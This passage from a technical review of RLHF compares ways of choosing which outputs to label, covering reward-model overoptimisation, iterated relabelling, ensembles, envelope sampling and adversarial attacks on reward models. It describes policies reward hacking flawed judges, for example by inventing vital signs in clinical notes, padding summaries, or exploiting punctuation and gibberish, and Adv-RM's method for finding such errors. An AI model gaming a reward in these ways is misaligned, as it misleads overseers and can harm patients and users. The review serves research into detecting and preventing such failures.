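In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) had earlier arrived at a similar rule by studying how fast DPO learns. Their analysis assumes a short list of possible responses and exact gradients. If DPO samples pairs uniformly, the bound on its error in any reward gap is 0.588ᵀ after T updates. With their mixed sampler, the bound is 0.611 to the power (2ᵀ − 1). After five updates, the bound is 0.07 with uniform sampling and about 0.0000002 with the mixed sampler.

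Real training can't come close to that speed, because it estimates the gradient from a limited number of noisy labels. With noise, the error is only guaranteed to fall to about 14 times the noise level. The analysis also gives every response its own adjustable score, so it doesn't cover how well labels on one response generalise to others.

The practical sampler takes bigger steps than PILAF, using an exponent of ½ where PILAF uses τ. At τ = 0.1, its two variants would correspond to β = 5 and β = 15. Shi and colleagues trained policies for three rounds, with a reward model supplying the labels and judging the results. They repeated the runs with three random seeds and measured the win rate over the starting model on test prompts:

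| Source of the labelled pairs | Safe-RLHF dataset | Iterative-Prompt dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 73.3% ± 0.5 | 79.0% ± 0.9 |
| Current policy | 78.3% ± 0.2 | 83.5% ± 0.9 |
| One response from each | 78.7% ± 0.2 | 82.1% ± 1.3 |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% ± 0.8 | 84.4% ± 1.7 |

The paper's headline gains of 7.4 and 5.4 percentage points are for the mixed sampler over labelling only the starting policy's responses. Labelling the current policy's responses accounts for 5.0 and 4.5 of those points. The mixed sampler adds the other 2.4 and 0.9, and the 0.9 is well within the spread between runs. For a developer with a fixed labelling budget, labelling responses from the current policy seems to matter more than the exact formula for sampling them.

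Drawing one response in every pair from the starting policy has had mixed results. It did about as well as current-policy sampling on Safe-RLHF, slightly worse on Iterative-Prompt, and earned less reward in both PILAF experiments. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* warns against comparing with responses from such a weak policy, as described earlier. PILAF's extra lopsided pairs don't necessarily contradict this, since the policy variants it uses stay close to the current policy. PILAF's analysis also finds that labels are most informative when the two responses are close in quality but would change the model in different ways.

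### Where older or offline data do as well

Work from 2026 also supports labelling the current policy's responses. In particular, Asghari and colleagues found that training on random pairs of these responses worked better than offline training. However, a reward model supplied those labels, as in the PILAF and sampler experiments. The advantage may be smaller with human labels, because people find it hard to compare responses of similar quality.

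Offline data can be enough when the task is easy or the starting model already gives good responses. Ziegler and colleagues found this for style, and Tajwar and colleagues found it for average-length responses. Tang and colleagues also found an exception for general chat. When the policy trained only on winning responses, offline training on the original chat data matched online training and did slightly better at larger KL distances.

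Responses from other models can also be useful. The best DPO policy in *ActiveUltraFeedback* was trained on fixed pairs of responses, one from a large model and one from a small model. However, the study had no online runs for comparison, and the same pairs produced its worst reward model. DPO results alone are therefore not a sufficient basis for choosing data when a developer plans to optimise against a reward model.

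New labels can be added to old ones instead of replacing them. Anthropic and Meta both kept earlier comparisons in their training data, and Kim and colleagues' theory, discussed earlier, supports combining current responses with a fixed, varied set. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared ways of reusing data over four rounds of simulated labelling and found that pooling all the labels worked much better than the others.

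## Overoptimisation experiments with a known true reward

Finding the point where a policy starts to get worse requires measuring its true reward on thousands of outputs at every stage of training. Most experiments use scores from a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The gold model labels pairs of responses, and a smaller "proxy" reward model learns from those labels. The policy then trains against the proxy while the gold model scores the policy's outputs.

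### The 2022 baseline

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team then optimised against the proxies using best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself.

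They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it is 5.9 when n is 1,000 and 10.0 when n is 60,000. These curves fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The coefficient a sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. The team fitted both separately for each method. They chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

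The formulas also give the point at which further optimisation has erased the whole gain. Under best-of-n, gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. That doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because it uses far more KL divergence to achieve the same gain. When the team plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike.

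Policies overoptimised less when the proxy reward model was larger or trained on more labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, however, even the larger reward models were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the true reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both.

The study collected no new labels as the policy changed. It only estimated what they would do. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

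k × (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)) = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

The extra rounds therefore add b × d × log k. By this formula, the second round adds 0.69 × b × d, the third adds 0.41 × b × d and the fourth adds 0.29 × b × d. The extra rounds don't reduce the errors reflected in a. The team attributes these errors partly to noise, because picking the highest scores always picks some responses that the proxy overrated by chance. The formula must fail for large enough k, because log k grows without limit.

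These curves are now a historical baseline. Aouad and colleagues updated the design in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their square-root-of-the-logarithm law explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. However, they also labelled only the starting policy's responses, and they selected or reweighted stored responses instead of training a policy.

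### Relabelling after every round

Wolf and colleagues ran the closest test of relabelling as the policy drifts. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs, and they trained a new proxy with 70 or 160 million parameters on the labels. They then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps, with a KL penalty weak enough to let it drift far. Nearly all the results cover eight random seeds.

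In the first round, gold reward collapsed to below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, with each policy restarting from the base model, gold reward stayed positive even at high divergence, however the team combined the labels:

| Labels behind the fourth reward model | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Much better than round one |
| A sample from every round | 1,000 | Slightly better again |
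| All rounds pooled | 4,000 | Best, especially at divergences of 50 to 200 |

The latest-round result is the most informative for choosing queries. The fourth reward model learned from as many labels as the first, so training set size can't explain the improvement. The difference is that the first set covered the starting policy's responses and the fourth covered those of a policy already trained against an earlier reward model. The fourth set consisted of optimised-policy queries because each new policy restarted from the base model.

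However, reaching that point took 4,000 labels in total, and no run used all 4,000 on the starting policy's responses. The lead from pooling therefore reflects both better-chosen labels and more of them. The larger number may matter a lot, since reward models in the 2022 experiments did not begin to improve until they had more than 1,000 labels.

Proxy and gold reward moved closer together with each round. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and every design still showed a little overoptimisation after four. The log k formula predicts diminishing gains, but it assumes each round starts where the last one stopped, whereas the best results came from starting over each round.

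Average scores also showed only part of the problem. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. The mismatch grew again at high divergence in every round, so even the later reward models were less reliable once the policy had moved far enough.

The policy's starting point in each round mattered as much as the labels. When training continued from the previous policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. The team attributes this to the policy's outputs becoming less varied. Starting from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement, but the worst runs did not recover. Restarting from the base model was the most robust choice, although it limits how far the policy can improve.

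Training on a corrected reward model therefore does not always repair a policy that has already exploited the old one. The Atari agents of 2018 usually recovered when new labels arrived, but a language model that has collapsed onto a few kinds of response may produce too few other kinds for the new reward model to reinforce.

### Reweighting old labels

A cheaper option is to keep the old labels but change how much each one counts. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model during policy training without buying any new labels. Each labelled pair of responses A and B gets the importance weight

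w = (π(A) / π₀(A)) × (π(B) / π₀(B))

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy that wrote the pair. If the current policy is three times as likely to write A and half as likely to write B, the pair counts 1.5 times as much as before.

This weighting applies the change of measure from the theory section to training. With unlimited labels, the weighted loss has the same minimum as a loss on fresh pairs from the current policy. The weights matter most when the reward model is too limited to be right everywhere, because they make it prioritise accuracy on the current policy's behaviour. With unlimited data, a model that could represent the true reward exactly would learn it even without the weights.

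With a limited number of labels, the weights vary too much. In the earlier example, the starting policy produces an output once in 1,000 attempts and the trained policy produces it 96% of the time. A pair comparing that output with an ordinary one would count about 22,000 times as much as a pair of ordinary outputs. A set of 500 pairs contains one such comparison on average, so a single label, possibly a wrong one, would decide what the reward model learns. About 37% of such sets contain none, and no weighting can help those. Ackermann and colleagues proved an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight, so a weight ten times larger requires roughly 100 times as many labels for the same guarantee.

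In their language-model experiments, they therefore shrink the weights. They replace the denominator with a mixture of 90% old policy and 10% current policy, then raise the resulting ratio to the power 0.001. The mixture caps the ratio at 10, which the power reduces to about 1.002. A pair that the current policy is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely to write than the old policy still keeps about 90% of its weight, so the weights are far more even than the theory calls for.

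The method still outperformed standard training. On summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter model, an 8-billion-parameter gold model rated the policy's summaries above the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard training and 73.6% with the new method, averaged over three seeds. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 64.9% to 79.8%. On chatbot instructions, the gains were only about 3 points. The method took about 19% longer than standard training.

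However, the method also changes the KL penalty. After each retraining, it measures the policy's distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. Ackermann and colleagues tested the parts separately on summarisation, with one run each:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Reset of the value estimates only | 60.0% |
| New reference point for the KL penalty, old reward model | 67.5% |
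| Full method, one retraining | 68.6% |
| Full method, two retrainings | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point while keeping the old reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The other 4.2 points may come from the weights, but none of these tests retrained the reward model with equal weights. Retraining alone might have helped, because the policy would have faced a model with slightly different errors. In another comparison, exponents between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates from 70.0% to 74.3%, with no clear trend. If the weights were the main cause of the improvement, changing their strength should have made more of a difference.

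Reweighting can recover the part of the benefit of current-policy queries that comes from focusing a limited reward model on relevant behaviour. In a two-dimensional toy problem with a very small reward model, the full weights brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds, while standard training stalled. But reweighting can't show people behaviour that was missing from the original data, which matters most for a rare hack. No run collected new labels, so the experiments don't measure how much of the total benefit reweighting recovers.

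### Whether an ensemble disagrees about exploited outputs

Disagreement-based queries and ensemble penalties both depend on reward models giving different scores to the outputs that policies exploit, so studies of the penalties also indirectly test the queries.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies on the same gold labels, varying only the random seed. They compared the average of the five scores with two more cautious rewards:

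worst case = lowest of the five scores

penalised = average score − λ × variance of the scores

Some runs used labels of which 25% had been flipped at random, to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n sampling, for n up to 12,500, neither cautious reward led to overoptimisation, though the plain average did when the labels were noisy. Final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model on clean labels, and up to about 75% higher on noisy ones. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rewards reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which lowered performance.

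The team also tracked the variance of the five models' scores during reinforcement learning. With clean labels, it almost tripled when the policy maximised the average score. With noisy labels, it rose about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the average but only about 20% when it maximised the penalised reward. Policies that maximised the average were moving towards outputs on which the models disagreed, so a disagreement rule would have sent some of those outputs to the labeller. But the variance was averaged over all outputs, so it doesn't show that the outputs with the most disagreement were the most overrated. Coste and colleagues collected every label in advance, and they leave open whether ensembles help as much when new labels keep arriving.

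Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using human preference labels for summaries and chatbot responses. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. They combined these into five-member ensembles of two kinds: fine-tune ensembles, whose members all come from the same pretrained model, and pretrain ensembles, whose members each come from a different one.

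The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, with standard deviations below one percentage point, but they differed much more on the outputs that optimisation selects. When two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. The responses a reward model scored highest also got higher scores from models that shared its pretraining than from models that didn't, and this gap persisted at the largest size.

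This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that reward models fine-tuned from one network make the same mistakes, and explains why pretrain ensembles do better. In best-of-n summarisation, outputs chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's in 85.3% of comparisons on average, compared with 87.3% for a fine-tune ensemble and 90% for a pretrain ensemble. During reinforcement learning, gold reward eventually fell for many single models and fine-tune ensembles, but it fell for pretrain ensembles only at the smallest model size.

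### Hacks that fool every member

Even the pretrain ensembles missed some hacks. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for features that became much more common during training than they were in the human data, and plotted them for the ensemble and each of its members. On the chatbot task, about 8% of responses in the human data contained lists, compared with about half after training against the ensemble. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and dropped numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

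The ensemble's members all rewarded these changes, so the ensemble didn't prevent them. Ensembles tend to measure uncertainty well for close comparisons that resemble their training data, but underestimate it far from that data, where the members can all extrapolate a pattern in the same wrong way. For example, human labellers slightly preferred longer summaries, and optimisation turned this into a strong preference. The preference for lists is harder to explain from the labels, because lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses.

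A disagreement rule would have given list-heavy responses low priority, although half the trained policy's responses contained lists. Sampling from that policy would have shown them to labellers immediately. The study collected no new labels, so its results don't show how many comparisons would have been needed to remove the preference for lists. A novelty rule might also have selected the much longer summaries, depending on how it measured distance.

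More recent results show the same weakness. Wolf and colleagues built ensembles from the reward models of successive rounds, so the members differed in the behaviour they had learned from as well as in their random seeds. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging these models did no better than using the latest one alone. With 160 million parameters, both the average and the worst case improved substantially, and by the fourth round they came close to a single model trained on all the labels. Pooling the labels is still simpler and avoids running several reward models throughout policy training.

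*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the reward wherever an ensemble's value estimates disagree or simulated annotators give inconsistent ratings. It reports up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents in small grid worlds. But the method assumes that larger errors in the reward come with greater uncertainty, and that assumption fails for the list-heavy responses. Its success in grid worlds is therefore weak evidence that disagreement would reveal the hacks language models find.

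### When the gold model shares the error

A gold model is also a flawed reward model. Suppose a proxy overrates padded summaries by 2 points compared with human judgement, and the gold model overrates them by 1. The experiment then measures a gap of 1 point, which is half the proxy's actual error. If both models overrate padding by 2 points, the experiment shows no overoptimisation even when the policy pads every summary.

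Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence of this. Their main evaluator was a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data as the proxies. When they switched to PaLM-2, which had not seen that data, they found more reward hacking under reinforcement learning. The choice of judge can therefore change whether a method appears to work. Ackermann and colleagues repeated their main comparison with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. But the same model also supplied the training labels, so it served as a second gold model and not as an independent check.

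Repeated labelling makes the problem harder to see. Each round brings the proxy closer to the gold model, including its mistakes, so the gap between their scores can shrink even if people would judge the outputs to be getting worse. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people actually want. Human labels can also differ from what people want. The 2019 labellers rewarded copied sentences, but the researchers could still read the summaries and disagree with the labels.

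Gold labels are also cleaner than human labels. In the 2022 experiments and in Ackermann and colleagues' main ones, the response with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred. Coste and colleagues flipped some labels at random, which is more realistic, but random errors average out over many labels, while a bias that labellers share does not. Relabelling may therefore look more effective in these simulations than it would with people.

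A flawed gold model could also bias a comparison between query rules. Suppose optimised-policy sampling finds padded summaries before any other rule does. If the gold model overrates padding, it will label those summaries as better and train the proxy to prefer padding. A rule therefore gets credit only for finding errors that the gold model doesn't share. Using a judge with different pretraining and different preference data would reduce this bias, as would asking people to check a sample of outputs from the point where gold reward peaks and from well beyond it.

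## Experiments that label what the optimised policy would produce

Wolf and colleagues needed several rounds of labelling and retraining before gold reward stopped collapsing. Dandapanthula and colleagues asked how much a single round can achieve if a developer chooses the right outputs to label. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Pick a source of outputs, draw a small number from it, and get a trusted label for each.
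2. Use the labels to correct the judge, for example by rewriting its scoring instructions.
3. Train the policy against the corrected judge.

In these experiments, the judge is a language model following written instructions rather than a reward model trained on comparisons, and each label is a score for one output. The source in the first step can be the starting policy, a trial copy of the policy trained against the uncorrected judge, or the envelope, which gives more weight to the trial copy's rarer outputs.

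### How the envelope works

In their regret bound, described earlier, the choice of outputs to label controls the largest density ratio between the policies that training might produce and the labelled distribution. Nobody can compute that ratio in advance, because it depends on the true reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that the true reward and the corrected judge both lie within a certain distance of the current judge, and they prepare for every reward function in that range. The envelope gives each output y the probability

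(highest probability of y under any policy optimised for a plausible reward) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This choice makes the worst density ratio as small as it can be. For any labelled distribution, the worst ratio is at least as large as the average ratio, and that average is Z. Under the envelope, the ratio is exactly Z for every output, so no other distribution does better. The argument comes from a 1987 theorem on data compression by Yuri Shtarkov.

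The envelope is optimal only for this part of the bound. The other part is the judge's remaining error after correction. That error also depends on where the labels fall, and the theory gives a rough upper limit for it.

To define the plausible rewards, the researchers set two limits on how they may differ from the judge's scores. Over the trial copy's outputs, the differences can have a standard deviation of at most M, and the largest and smallest can be at most S apart. If the trial copy produces an output with probability s, the envelope multiplies that probability by

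w(s) = 1 / (s + (1 − s) × exp(−β × D))

and then rescales, where D is the smaller of S and M/√(s(1 − s)). Suppose β and S are both 2, M is at least 1, and the trial copy produces three outputs 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% of the time. The envelope changes those shares to about 52%, 45% and 2.7%.

To sample from the envelope, a program draws outputs from the trial copy and keeps each with probability w(s)/exp(β × S). In the example, this probability is about 2% for the most common output and 95% for the rarest, and the program makes about 29 draws for each output it keeps for labelling. It needs no labels to decide which outputs to keep, because the language model can calculate the probability of its own text.

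The reweighting also brings back some of the good outputs that the judge underrates, which plain optimised-policy sampling misses.

A developer usually can't check whether the true reward lies in the assumed range. The researchers suggest setting M near the judge's typical error on the trial copy's outputs, but nobody knows that error before labelling some of those outputs.

### Many rare errors

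The theory's clearest result is for a policy with one good output and K bad ones. The bad outputs together make up a share ε of what the policy produces, and the judge overrates them all by the same amount. Each label corrects the score of only the output it covers, so making the judge safe requires labelling all K bad outputs.

This is the coupon-collector problem. If every draw gave one of the K bad outputs at random, the first draw would always find a new one, but the last missing output would take K draws on average. The expected total is K × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K), or roughly K log K, which is 72 draws when K = 20. If the starting policy produces bad outputs only 1% of the time, 99 in 100 labels go to the good output, and the total rises to about 7,200. In general, sampling from the starting policy takes on the order of (K/ε) log K labels, where ε is the probability of a bad output. Dandapanthula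 and colleagues proved that the envelope needs only on the order of K log K, and that no source of independent draws can improve on that order.

The assumption that each label corrects a single output is pessimistic, because a real reward model trained on one padded summary will probably lower its scores for other padded summaries. But training still requires a first example, and finding one by sampling from the starting policy takes 100 labels on average when ε is 1%.

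This result is also a better argument against starting-policy queries than for the envelope. The judge overrates every bad output equally, so the trial copy produces them all about equally often. Labelling its outputs without reweighting therefore also takes about K log K labels.

### Invented vital signs in clinical notes

The main experiment used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. Another model, Qwen3-8B, scored each note for completeness on nine elements, including vital signs. This scoring encouraged invented details. In one encounter, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but Qwen3-8B gave full marks to a note that listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other figures.

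The researchers used GPT-5.6 Terra in place of physicians. For each query rule, it assessed eight notes, one from each of the same eight encounters. A related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the judge's instructions to fix the disagreements it found. The team then trained the note-writer against the new judge and repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds. A severe fabrication is a note with at least three invented numerical vital signs:

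| Training updates | Severe fabrication, starting-policy queries | Severe fabrication, envelope queries | Quality, starting-policy queries | Quality, envelope queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| 32 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.663 | 0.659 |
| 64 | 15.1% | 2.1% | 0.589 | 0.666 |
| 128 | 19.8% | 1.0% | 0.563 | 0.658 |

The judge's original completeness score rose in both groups, to 0.875 with starting-policy queries and 0.852 with envelope queries, even though quality fell with starting-policy queries. A developer who stopped at 32 updates would have seen no difference between the two rules.

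The rewritten instructions help explain the result. The editor added rules against unsupported claims even when working from the starting policy's notes, but the penalties were mild. In one version, a false claim normally limited an element to 1 point out of 2, while leaving out vital signs that nobody had mentioned scored 0, so a note could still score higher by inventing them. The instructions based on envelope queries gave invented numbers the minimum score.

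The size of the effect is uncertain. Of the 38 severe fabrications behind the 19.8% figure, 26 came from a single seed, and the 95% interval runs from 4.7% to 42.2%. The researchers also reused one seed's labelled notes and rewritten instructions to train twice more, for 64 updates each time. In these runs, severe fabrications appeared in 15 of 128 notes with starting-policy queries and 10 of 128 with envelope queries, a much smaller gap than in the main runs.

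An earlier version of the experiment used larger, older models, with Claude Opus 4.8 as both reviewer and editor. The severe fabrication rate was 0.8% before training, 22.1% after training against the uncorrected judge, 17.4% with starting-policy queries and 0.2% with envelope queries. This version used only one seed, but each figure is based on 1,600 notes.

The fabrication counts are probably fairly reliable even with a language model reviewing instead of physicians, because a reviewer can check an invented blood pressure against the transcript. The quality scores depend more on the reviewer's taste, and in both versions the reviewer and the editor came from the same company.

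In the final training, the note-writer learned from only 32 comparisons per run, all between notes that the starting policy had written. A policy that generated new notes and trained for much longer could find other flaws in the corrected judge.

### Optimised-policy queries without reweighting

An appendix to the clinical study adds the most useful comparison for choosing a rule. The team labelled notes straight from the trial copy, without reweighting. They also tried an envelope that departed further from the trial copy, by lowering the target share of notes kept from 80% to 50%. After 64 updates, the results over the three seeds were:

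| Source of the eight labelled notes | Quality | Severe fabrications in 192 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.589 | 29 |
| Trial copy | 0.680 | 1 |
| Envelope, 80% kept | 0.666 | 4 |
| Envelope, 50% kept | 0.630 | 11 |

Plain optimised-policy queries did at least as well as the envelope. The difference in quality was within the margin of error, but plain queries led to notes with about one fewer unsupported claim each, a statistically clear difference. Of the 24 notes each rule selected, 17 were the same. The benefit in this task therefore came almost entirely from labelling the optimised policy's outputs, and more reweighting, if anything, made the results worse.

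### Trivia questions with two possible answers

The second experiment used the flattering judge described at the start, which had raised the error rate on trivia questions from 3.1% to 37.7% at β = 4. With only two possible answers to each question, the researchers could calculate the effect of every label exactly. A label replaced the judge's score for that answer with the true one. After 256 draws, the average error rates were:

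- 33.5% with starting-policy queries
- 4.8% with optimised-policy queries
- 2.1% with envelope queries

Nearly all of the starting policy's answers were correct, so labelling them rarely caught one that the reward model overrated. Over a third of the trial copy's answers were wrong, as were half of the envelope's.

These figures count draws, including repeated answers that nobody would need to label again. When the team counted only distinct answers, starting-policy queries still did badly, with a 36.9% error rate after 58 labels, compared with 21.6% for optimised-policy queries and 19.4% for the envelope. A smaller judge gave similar results, with 3.3% error for optimised-policy queries and 2.3% for the envelope after 256 draws.

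However, the setup exaggerates the weakness of starting-policy queries. Each question had two answers, so confirming the right one also identifies the wrong one, but the experiment corrected only the labelled answer. With that inference, one label per question would have been enough under any rule, and the 256 draws covered the 58 usable questions about four times each. The same inference isn't possible in open-ended writing, because knowing that one note is accurate doesn't reveal which others contain invented details.

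Stronger optimisation pressure also requires more labelling. At β = 8, the error rate was 89.5% with the uncorrected judge and still 47.3% after 64 envelope draws.

### When the errors differ in size

Reweighting matters more when the judge overrates some outputs much more than others. Dandapanthula and colleagues simulated four bad outputs, each with a true reward of −1, which together made up 1% of the starting policy's behaviour. The judge scored them 8, 5, 3 and 1.5, and scored good outputs correctly at 0. The table applies the exponential tilt at β = 2, assuming the four bad outputs start out equally common:

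| Output | Share before any correction | After correcting the worst error | After correcting two | After correcting three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 8 | 99.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Scored 5 | 0.25% | 96% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Scored 3 | 0.005% | 1.8% | 49% | under 0.1% |
| Scored 1.5 | 0.0002% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Good outputs | 0.004% | 1.7% | 48% | 95% |

Nearly all the labels on the trial copy's outputs go to the first error. A set of 64 has only about a 15% chance of including the second error, which then takes over the final policy. In the simulation, regret started at about 4.0 and stayed above 3.4 with any number of optimised-policy labels up to the maximum of 64. With 64 envelope labels, regret fell below 0.2.

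Drawing half the labels from the starting policy and half from the trial copy did not help either. This mixture protects good behaviour that the trial copy no longer produces, but it still rarely includes the second and third errors.

Repeated labelling would probably solve the same problem. Each correction makes the next error common, so a developer could find the four errors one at a time by training a new trial copy after every round. That would take several training runs, while the envelope needs one. The study tested only one round, so it doesn't show which approach takes fewer resources overall.

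The simulation also favours the envelope, because the researchers used the true errors to set the envelope's limits. The number of labels needed grew with the number of possible outputs, because the envelope can't separate harmless rare outputs from harmful ones. Removing over 90% of the regret took 16 labels with 5 outputs and 64 labels with 17.

Sampling is an even bigger obstacle. In the five-output version, the keep-or-discard method would need about 13 million draws for each output it kept. The alternative is to train a policy on the judge's score plus a bonus of (1/β) × log w(s), which makes the policy's outputs follow the envelope. This worked in small problems where the researchers could list every output, but they have not yet shown that it works at scale for language models. The clinical experiment avoided the problem by keeping the envelope close to the trial copy, so the strong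 reweighting that succeeded in the simulation has not been tested on real text.

### Training a policy to find disagreement at high reward

Optimised-policy queries can also waste labels on outputs that deserve their high scores. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, describe a method called Adv-RM that adds uncertainty to the search. It trains a policy to find responses that one reward model, the target, scores highly and a second scores very low. If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ the second model's, the policy earns

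R₁ − λ × R₂

whenever R₁ is above the average for the starting policy's responses to that prompt, and less otherwise. The team used values of λ between 8 and 12, so the search puts most weight on responses that the second model rejects.

As a comparison, they trained another policy on the target's score alone, for three times as long as gave the best results. An attack counted as successful if the target preferred the new response to an ordinary one and human judges preferred the ordinary one. People judged 50 pairs for each method:

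| Target reward model | Policy trained on the target's score alone | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 18% | 79% |

Skywork gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron rewarded some long texts that had gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 rewarded text without punctuation. The heavily optimised policies often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

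Disagreement alone was a poor guide to errors. In a test with a gold reward model, its correlation with true quality was only −0.05 on the starting policy's responses but −0.70 on the adversarial policy's. When the team removed the requirement that responses score highly on the target, the attack success rate fell to zero. These results are good evidence for combining uncertainty with the direction of optimisation when searching for errors.

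To repair the reward model, the team added about 1,000 pairs to its training data. Without human labelling, they marked the adversarial response in each pair as worse than an above-average response from the starting policy. The human judgements in the table suggest that this shortcut is mostly safe, though for the two Nemotron models about a fifth of the assumed labels would have been wrong or applied to near-ties. The team then attacked the new reward model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

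Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as under ordinary training. In tests with a gold reward model, they showed little reward hacking, although their best gold reward was only slightly higher. Accuracy on a standard benchmark barely reflected the extra stability, rising from 83.3% to 84.0%. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) supports the general approach. It found that adversarially trained reward models produced policies that a language-model judge preferred and that stayed closer to the starting model.

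Adv-RM took three times as much compute as standard training. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the policy worse, probably because the adversarial responses were too alike. As is usual with ensembles, the method can miss shared errors, because the search does not favour responses that both reward models overrate. The experiments did not test 1,000 human labels on other outputs, so they don't show how Adv-RM compares with spending money on labels.

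### Why errors near the top of the scale matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give another argument for labelling the optimised policy's responses in *Chasing the Tail*. They rank the starting policy's responses from 0 to 1 by true quality and consider a reward model that misorders some of them. The exponential tilt multiplies the probability of a response with predicted rank u by e^(βu). At β = 10, the responses that the reward model ranks in the top tenth make up 63% of the trained policy's output, and those it ranks in the bottom half make up 0.7%.

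The effect of a reward model's error therefore depends on where in the ranking it occurs. With a perfect reward model, the average true rank at β = 10 is 0.900. Reversing the order of the worst half of responses lowers it only to 0.898, while reversing the best half lowers it to 0.595, not far above the starting policy's 0.5. The two flawed reward models misorder the same number of pairs, so an ordinary accuracy test on the starting policy's responses would give them the same score.

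The calculation assumes that responses of equal true quality get equal scores, so it leaves out the case where a reward model overrates one odd kind of poor response but scores similarly poor ones correctly, as in the padding example. The calculation does cover mistakes in ranking good responses, which are a separate reason to collect labels at the high end.

Labelling another model's responses instead can make the final policy worse, even when those responses are better. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on pairs of responses to medical questions, labelled by GPT-4.1. When the pairs came from the starting policy, the final policy won 26.8% of comparisons with a stronger model. When they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes much better responses, it won only 22.4% and scored lower on a medical benchmark. Using both sets, which doubled the number of labels, raised the win rate to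 30.7% but left the benchmark score unchanged. The team suspects that the reward model learned surface features of Gemini's style.

They had more success using strong responses to write rubrics, lists of specific criteria for each prompt. A language model compared two excellent responses, identified what separated them, and added that to the list. Rubrics built from four varied pairs gave a 34.4% win rate and the best benchmark score, and overoptimisation started later. But GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the win rates may partly reflect a preference for its own criteria. The study also didn't try labelling responses from a policy optimised against the reward model. Those responses would have scored highly without being written in another model's style.

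### The missing comparison with disagreement and novelty

None of these language-model studies compares labelling the optimised policy's outputs with choosing what to label by disagreement and by novelty at the same labelling cost. The clinical and trivia experiments have no group that uses disagreement or novelty. Adv-RM compares ways of attacking a reward model, and its training pairs need no human labels.

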